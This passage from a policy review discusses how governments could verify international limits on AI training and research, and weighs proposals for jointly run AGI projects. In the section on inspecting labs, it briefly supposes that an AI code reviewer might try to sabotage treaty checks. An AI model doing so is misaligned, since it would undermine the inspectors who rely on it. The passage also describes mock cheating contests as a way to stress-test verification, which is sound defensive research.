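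Repeating the declared work shows that it happened, but the owner may also have done other work. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to estimate how much calculation a site could have performed, for instance from its power use, and subtract everything the owner has declared. If nothing significant is left over, the site had no spare capacity for a secret training run.

This accounting has a margin of error, which matters more at large sites. If inspectors could measure the work of 100,000 H100s to within 1%, the uncertainty would equal the output of 1,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days. The same margin would not be a problem for a treaty that limited only runs the size of Grok 4's, since 1,000 H100s would take more than 30 years to complete one.

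Two firms are testing parts of these systems. Amodo, the engineering company that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, said in August 2026 that it was building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a set of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, and publishes the results even when they are bad. Both projects are tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

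### People who would know

A secret training run requires engineers, electricians, suppliers and officials, any of whom might report it. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly because these need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money to an engineer in an authoritarian country.

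Interviews are also well established. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. But Baker and colleagues say that nobody knows how well whistleblowing or interviews would work, because this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know it.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other country's permission. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to track foreign computing power as they already track the material for nuclear weapons. It thinks the agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments needed an agreement before better verification technology was ready.

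Intelligence is hard to use as proof, however, because an agency that shows its evidence may expose its source. Intelligence can also be wrong. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence to the UN Security Council about Iraq's biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and much of it turned out to be false. International inspectors in Iraq at the time had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. A government accused of hiding a data centre would have good reason to demand an inspection.

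### Research that fits on eight chips

A treaty that limits AI training but allows research on algorithms would gradually lose its effect as algorithms improved. Scher examines how governments could verify a ban on such research, without settling exactly what the ban should cover. He drew ideas from other fields, past agreements and the way labs work, then narrowed them to 28 mechanisms, which he ranked informally by their benefits and drawbacks. He didn't test any of them, so the paper only suggests which ones are worth trying.

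AI research is hard to monitor because it often needs very little hardware. Scher cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much work in three days and would draw about as much power as four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. The draft treaty he co-wrote in 2025 doesn't require monitoring even for 16 H100s, so about half of these methods could have been developed on hardware exempt from its monitoring.

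Inspectors still have several advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Few people can advance the frontier, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would work best for detecting hidden projects. Organisations known to have the right skills, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would have to declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. AI systems would read their code, and a human inspector would look only at the possible violations they flagged. Auditors could also work inside a lab full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI reviewer would be cheaper and might reveal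 fewer secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tricked it and that it wasn't trying to sabotage the checks.

Scher also wants inspectors to review all training at monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. Someone who had secretly invented a better algorithm would then have trouble using it on many chips. This is probably more practical than trying to find every small experiment, but it can't stop anyone who also has a large hidden data centre.

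Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem because they could run both experiments and AI models that do the research. For now, a secret project needs chips and rare human experts. If AI can do the research by the time governments sign an agreement, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify.

### Inspecting a lab without learning its secrets

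An inspector with full access to a lab can also copy its best ideas. A 1987 missile treaty handled this conflict by limiting access. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they could measure and scan what came out but had no right to watch the workers build it. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because the valuable part is often what an inspector needs to check.

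Harack and colleagues propose a solution with three steps:

1. While a lab trains a model, its equipment produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data involved. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The lab takes the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. The computers there recalculate the code, which shows whether the lab has brought the real data.
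3. The other country's tests run on the data inside the building, and only the result comes out.

A testing system that can send out only "pass" or "fail" can't leak the model's weights, since a trillion weights take up roughly a terabyte. The country doing the checking also keeps its tests secret, because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, and because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information.

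Many new AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic did this. He thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely today. But its designers built it to protect commercial data, and he wouldn't rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break in.

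Secrecy also weakens the checks, because inspectors who receive only "pass" or "fail" can't notice something odd that nobody thought to test for, as a person walking through a factory might. When results are unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving on to closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. They also warn that a government could misuse the system to gather information or power, and suggest that any equipment able to switch chips off should need approval from several parties.

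### How nuclear and chemical inspection compare

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for AI verification. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the agency's methods one by one. The agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects sites, monitors them with cameras, studies satellite images and takes samples from surfaces. Most of these methods have an equivalent for AI. A chip registry, for example, resembles nuclear material accounts because both track a scarce physical object that few places can make.

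AI inspectors have no equivalent of the environmental sampling used in nuclear inspections. In 2003, IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian sites and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran hadn't declared. Computation leaves no such residue, so unless something recorded the work as it happened, inspectors who arrive a week later will find the same chips whether they were used to train a forbidden model or process bank payments. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium.

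Nuclear inspectors also have more time than AI inspectors would. If enough plutonium for one bomb goes missing, the IAEA aims to detect the loss within about a month. Colossus 2 could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in ten days, so an AI inspectorate would need equipment that reported continuously.

Inspections that cover only what a state declares can miss secret work, as happened in Iraq. The IAEA had been visiting Iraqi nuclear sites for years before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings close to the ones they had been checking. In 1997, governments responded with a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places in the countries that accept it.

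Chemical weapons are a closer match to AI in one respect, because ordinary factories can make some of the ingredients for legitimate reasons. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention declare such factories and admit inspectors. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. It may still deter some cheating, but negotiators of an AI agreement shouldn't assume that governments will risk a dispute by using a right to inspect.

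The number of inspections matters less than what inspectors can see. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to measure how intensive past arms-control checks were, stresses that verification tools differ greatly in value. By that standard, a treaty with ten visits a year to declared data centres could be weaker than one with a good chip registry and a single visit to a suspicious warehouse.

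### Where the checks run out

As algorithms improve, inspectors have to find smaller amounts of hardware. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, can perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 100-day run at such a site could match Grok 4's training run after a little over two years of progress. At the two- to sixfold annual rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would take between 16 months and three and a half years. Newer chips, which do more work per megawatt, would shorten this time.

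For that reason, Baker and colleagues don't think any agreement can permanently keep everyone from obtaining a particular AI ability. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before their abilities spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production, but this would place a heavy burden on everyone who uses chips.

Open-weight models cause a different problem, because a downloaded copy can run on a small number of chips. If a model was legal when its developer released it, there may be no later training run to detect.

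A model can also become more capable after inspectors have checked its training, for example through better tools or more computing time for each answer. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. That would mean handling millions of users' private conversations, which would make the confidentiality problem much worse.

Inspectors can check only what the rules specify. They might prove that a lab used fewer than 10²⁴ FLOP, or that its model scored below 50% on a test, without knowing whether the model was safe.

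### What would have to be built

Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this view under pessimistic assumptions, including that labs can spread training across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to check, because armed forces won't let rivals examine them. The estimates for individual parts vary widely:

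| What governments would need | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts at declared sites | Could start immediately, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little preparation |
| Simple devices outside the chip, such as network taps | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, then time to install |
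| New security features inside chips | Several years, including time to replace older chips |
| A full system for data-centre rules | A few years, up to about five |

The estimate of several months for devices such as network taps covers designing, building and first deploying them. Governments would then have to install the devices in data centres worldwide and satisfy themselves that a rival's best hackers couldn't defeat them. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how difficult and costly network monitoring would be on that scale.

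Very few people are working on how to check compliance. IFP counted barely 50 worldwide in August 2026, using a measure it called optimistic. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, attended by about 40 people, as the first of its kind.

Early work on verification would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. According to IFP, one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium that would pay for such clusters and then build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters, and win prizes for cheating without getting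 caught or for proving that someone else cheated. The results would be much better evidence of whether verification works than the designers' opinions.

A permanent inspectorate would cost more. The IAEA spends very roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections and covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations, which is close to the upper estimate of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. If AI inspections cost about the same, they would cost around a third as much each year as the compute for one frontier training run in late 2025. Continuous monitoring would add to the cost, and low limits on training could multiply the number of sites to inspect by ten or more.

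Chinese experts would have to take part from the start, since Beijing is unlikely to accept equipment that only Americans had designed and tested. There is some precedent for this. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and both countries later ratified a treaty that limited the size of tests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. IFP wants the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, but neither government has announced any joint work on them.

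The order in which governments act may matter as much as the cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals that can each pay to monitor the other. As chips accumulate during the pause, a secret project could catch up to the paused frontier faster, leaving less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter such a project costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In the paper's example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Matched safety research that both sides can verify extends it to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

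Those dates depend on the numbers Gan chose, and a real pause could last much longer or collapse sooner. But a full verification system might take up to five years to build. If governments began building it only after they paused, even the longest of Gan's pauses could end before it was ready.

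## Joint projects and international agencies

Inspection would be easier with fewer labs, so some proposals would have governments build the most capable AI together, in one project that all of them could watch from inside. Supporters often call this "a CERN for AI", while others want "an IAEA for AI" or "an IPCC for AI". The names cause confusion because these institutions do very different jobs.

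### What the model agencies do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses other people's research. One recent assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets nuclear safety standards and inspects sites, but doesn't build or run reactors. CERN does joint research, but it can't stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator. It also publishes its results, which might be too risky for an AI project. The most ambitious AI proposals call for developing a technology jointly and forbidding everyone else to develop it, and none of these organizations does both.

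*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible work of international bodies into eight functions. The table compares the paper's findings with the situation at the end of 2026.

| Function | 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build agreement on benefits and risks | OECD, G7 and others | Also the *International AI Safety Report* and a UN panel |
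| Do safety research | Nobody | AI safety institutes test some models together |
| Set safety standards | Two international standards bodies | Also the EU |
| Help states apply standards | Nobody | Very little |
| Monitor compliance | Nobody | European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Control chips and other inputs | American, Japanese and Dutch export controls | Export controls, now stricter |
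| Give more countries access to advanced AI | Nobody | No international body, though Chinese labs release open-weight models |
| Develop frontier AI | Nobody | Nobody |

Most of the progress has been in assessment, which requires little of governments. Even a shared safety laboratory would be much harder to set up. Ho and colleagues point out that its researchers would need access to the best models, which labs might refuse for fear that someone would copy the models. The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how models are made.

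### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international body a monopoly on the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. The idea came from consultants including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all nuclear work with military uses. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases.

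President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy at the UN, and Baruch changed the plan. He left most mining to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end, so the Americans could have found out where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan.

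Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states destroy their atomic weapons within three months and that the veto stay. The Americans were equally sure to reject this. In December, ten countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

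Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that any of several causes might have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's bombs and expected its monopoly to last, until 1956 according to one war plan. Truman had picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough for the plan to succeed.

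Some of these problems would recur with AI. A treaty that made China declare all its chips before American labs slowed down would have the same flaw as Baruch's survey. In 1946, any inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government would have seemed to the Soviet government like preparation for an attack. Tests that reveal only "pass" or "fail" might ease that problem for AI, if engineers can make them secure. The leading country may again be overconfident, although public test scores make a ten-year lead harder to imagine.

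In other ways, AI would be harder to bring under joint control than nuclear technology was. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, whereas private companies own the frontier AI models and already sell them to millions of people. The world had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, and AI has caused nothing comparable.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's group had wanted. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited measures of this kind may be far more feasible than a monopoly. That seems right, but they came too late to prevent the arms race, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb by 1957.

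### Three ways to own AGI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the closest modern equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. Member states would jointly support one extremely secure facility, cut off from the internet and perhaps in Singapore, and ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit Scher and colleagues later chose for their halt. The paper doesn't set out a budget or voting rules, and it leaves aside whether governments would agree.

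Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a less demanding model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its history. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with a small group of allies. Members invested in the network, paid to use the satellites and shared the returns. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 60%. It still needed some allied votes for important decisions. Intelsat launched a satellite within a year and covered every continent by 1969. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

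Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would put up most of the founders' money and own 52% of the project, and the other eight would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies couldn't vote. The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's permission for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's training run.

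In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving ownership of AGI with companies and having people and governments all over the world buy shares in one or more of them. The companies would obey the safety rules of their home country. Investors would provide the money, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty first. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom thinks the present system is fairly close to this, since almost anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company, and Anthropic's plan to go public brings it closer.

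### Whether the race would stop

Joint ownership doesn't end a race by itself. The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat in 1971, and several regional networks followed. Bostrom points out that his own model and the Intelsat and CERN models would all need separate measures to stop competing projects. MAGIC includes a ban on such projects, but to enforce it, its members would have to find hidden data centres, as they would under a halt.

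China would have little reason to join on the terms Forethought and Bostrom offer. Forethought wants China to become a member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But even if China bought everything for sale, it would own 23% of a project in which the United States could make most decisions alone. Bostrom suggests capping any one foreign country's stake at perhaps 20%. In return for such a stake, China would have to restrain labs that are only months behind the American ones. Bostrom accepts that the offer wouldn't make rivals give up their own projects today, though he thinks it might make them less desperate to win.

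The United States might not want to share its lead either. Forethought replies that it shared its lead in satellite communications through Intelsat, when that lead was large and nobody had forced it to. A joint AGI project would also bring in foreign money and researchers and secure the supply of chips. But the United States needed partners for Intelsat, because a satellite network is useless without ground stations in other countries. A lab that has the chips can run AGI without foreign cooperation, and AGI would matter far more to the armed forces than Intelsat did.

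All of these designs are still proposals. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, and the world organisation Xi promotes is meant for sharing AI rather than building it jointly.

### Who would be in charge

A monopoly on AGI could give whoever controls it enormous power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build ASI might be able to disarm every other military and prevent anyone else from building it. Forethought calls this speculative, but if it is even partly right, the project's voting rules would be something like a world constitution.

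Under the Intelsat-style plan, major decisions such as when to release a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. However, the plan's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for founders' support. If companies, which can't vote, bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting percentage points, or 67.5%. If the treaty counted only those shares, the United States could make major decisions alone as well.

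Voting power in Bostrom's companies could be just as lopsided. He describes three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says these vote counts are only illustrations and wants votes to be widely spread. He also argues that his model would be fairer than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude about 96% of humanity. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and a purely American project at 0.96. Both are very unequal, and the comparison doesn't account for shares with extra votes.

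Supporters of a joint project reply that the realistic alternative is control by one country or a few companies. Governments that fear each other would insist on checks. Forethought proposes giving every founder a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, and splitting the encrypted weights so that six founders would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards would make a sudden American takeover harder. But a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half the computing would take place in the United States. Forethought is also unsure whether splitting the weights this way is technically feasible.

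The promise to renegotiate is also weaker than it was for Intelsat. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could wait for better terms. Forethought's draft treaty postpones a permanent agreement until up to five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States might be so far ahead that it no longer needed its partners, so Fearon's commitment problem applies to allies as well as enemies.

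### What outsiders would get

Countries that stay out of a joint project need a reason not to start their own. Ho and colleagues suggest offering them access to safe AI, and cite the IAEA's fuel bank as a precedent. The bank keeps a reserve of uranium for countries whose normal supply fails, so they have less reason to enrich their own. AI is harder to share safely, because a model that can repair a power grid's software may also be able to attack it. Poorer countries would also need electricity, training and local businesses to make much use of AI.

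MAGIC would share scientific discoveries with its members, starting with discoveries from narrow systems, such as new medicines. States outside it would get few benefits and would face controls on AI chips. Bostrom's model lets anyone invest, but people without savings would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them, and most of the tax on profits would go to the host country.

Forethought proposes the most specific offer. Countries that train no frontier models without permission would get cheap access to some of the project's AI, a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the 10% share of the profits. Half of that share would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. Suppose the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, which is ten times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. If 190 countries qualified,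 each would get about $260 million plus roughly $6 per inhabitant. Kenya, with around 55 million people, would receive about $600 million, or $11 a person. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, would get more than $2,600 a person.

Few governments would give up much for $11 a person, although the sum would grow if AGI made the world far richer. The promise about sovereignty might be worth more, if anyone could enforce it. Forethought also proposes excluding countries that break the rules from all AI-related trade.

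### If the project failed

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have to succeed with methods that hardly anyone uses today. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to develop AI whose limits researchers can establish in advance, and to stop whenever they can't show that a model is safe. They admit there is little evidence for such designs and that many competing groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten labs, which would be harder to secure than a single facility. If the ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC held, slow progress would not put a careless rival ahead.

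The project Forethought proposes could replace a lab that did poor work. Its huge training runs are supposed to give it enough of a lead to pause for months at a time. They would also bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control. But if the project became slow and bureaucratic, it could lose its lead and, with it, the chance to pause.

A single project may still be safer than several, even if it is badly run. If five independent projects each had a 3% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would is 14%. One joint project with a 10% risk would be more than three times as dangerous as any of the five, but safer than all of them together. Bostrom doesn't take a side on whether his model should have one company or several. He argues that competition is good if AGI is an ordinary technology, but that a company with rivals close behind can't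 easily stop to add safeguards.

### Countries other than the United States and China

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos that middle powers shouldn't be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the biggest cloud companies). In *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI*, Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) looked at government strategies on three continents and found a shared determination not to let Washington and Beijing alone decide the future of AI.

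These countries have some leverage over the United States. Forethought suggests that in a crisis they could withhold chips and chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on it. The Dutch company ASML's monopoly on EUV machines looks like their strongest leverage, but an embargo would only slow the production of new chips, and American companies could keep using the ones they already own. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and most of these countries depend on American military protection. Energy gives them less leverage, because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founders.

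Other democracies would bargain better with the United States as a group. European governments negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc, which strengthened their position and also suited the Americans, who wanted a quick deal. Forethought recommends that a few democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington about AGI.

Countries could also build a frontier model together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers" could do this by pooling their computing power, data and researchers, although the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States about 75%. The group could specialise in reliable AI for industries where mistakes have serious consequences. Taylor and Tan (2025), in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, compare the idea to Airbus, which European governments created to compete with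 Boeing, and point to the computing power that several organisations pooled for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model.

A coalition of middle powers could get the hardware to train a respectable model. The EU plans several AI "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, and 100,000 H100s could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Keeping up with the frontier afterwards would be much harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and says that no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching this. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, used to be sceptical of a joint project but now thinks it might become the only option, with governments paying because private investors in these countries couldn't. Airbus is a discouraging precedent on speed, since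 it took 33 years to deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing.

Brookings would prefer middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and control matter more than price. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) similarly argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for most purposes. This is sound economic advice if Ding is right about how countries gain from new technology, but following it would give these countries little protection if an American or Chinese lab lost control of its AI.

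Some proposals focus on that danger instead. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports calls for a coalition that Canada might lead. One advocate in the article said that people at the big American labs wanted middle powers to step in because they didn't trust their own government, but this claim is second-hand and anonymous. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* goes further and proposes an agreement under which middle powers would jointly deter anyone, including superpowers, from building ASI.

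Such a coalition would have to form early, because its control over chip supplies matters only while American labs still need more chips. By the time AGI was clearly close, the labs might already have enough.
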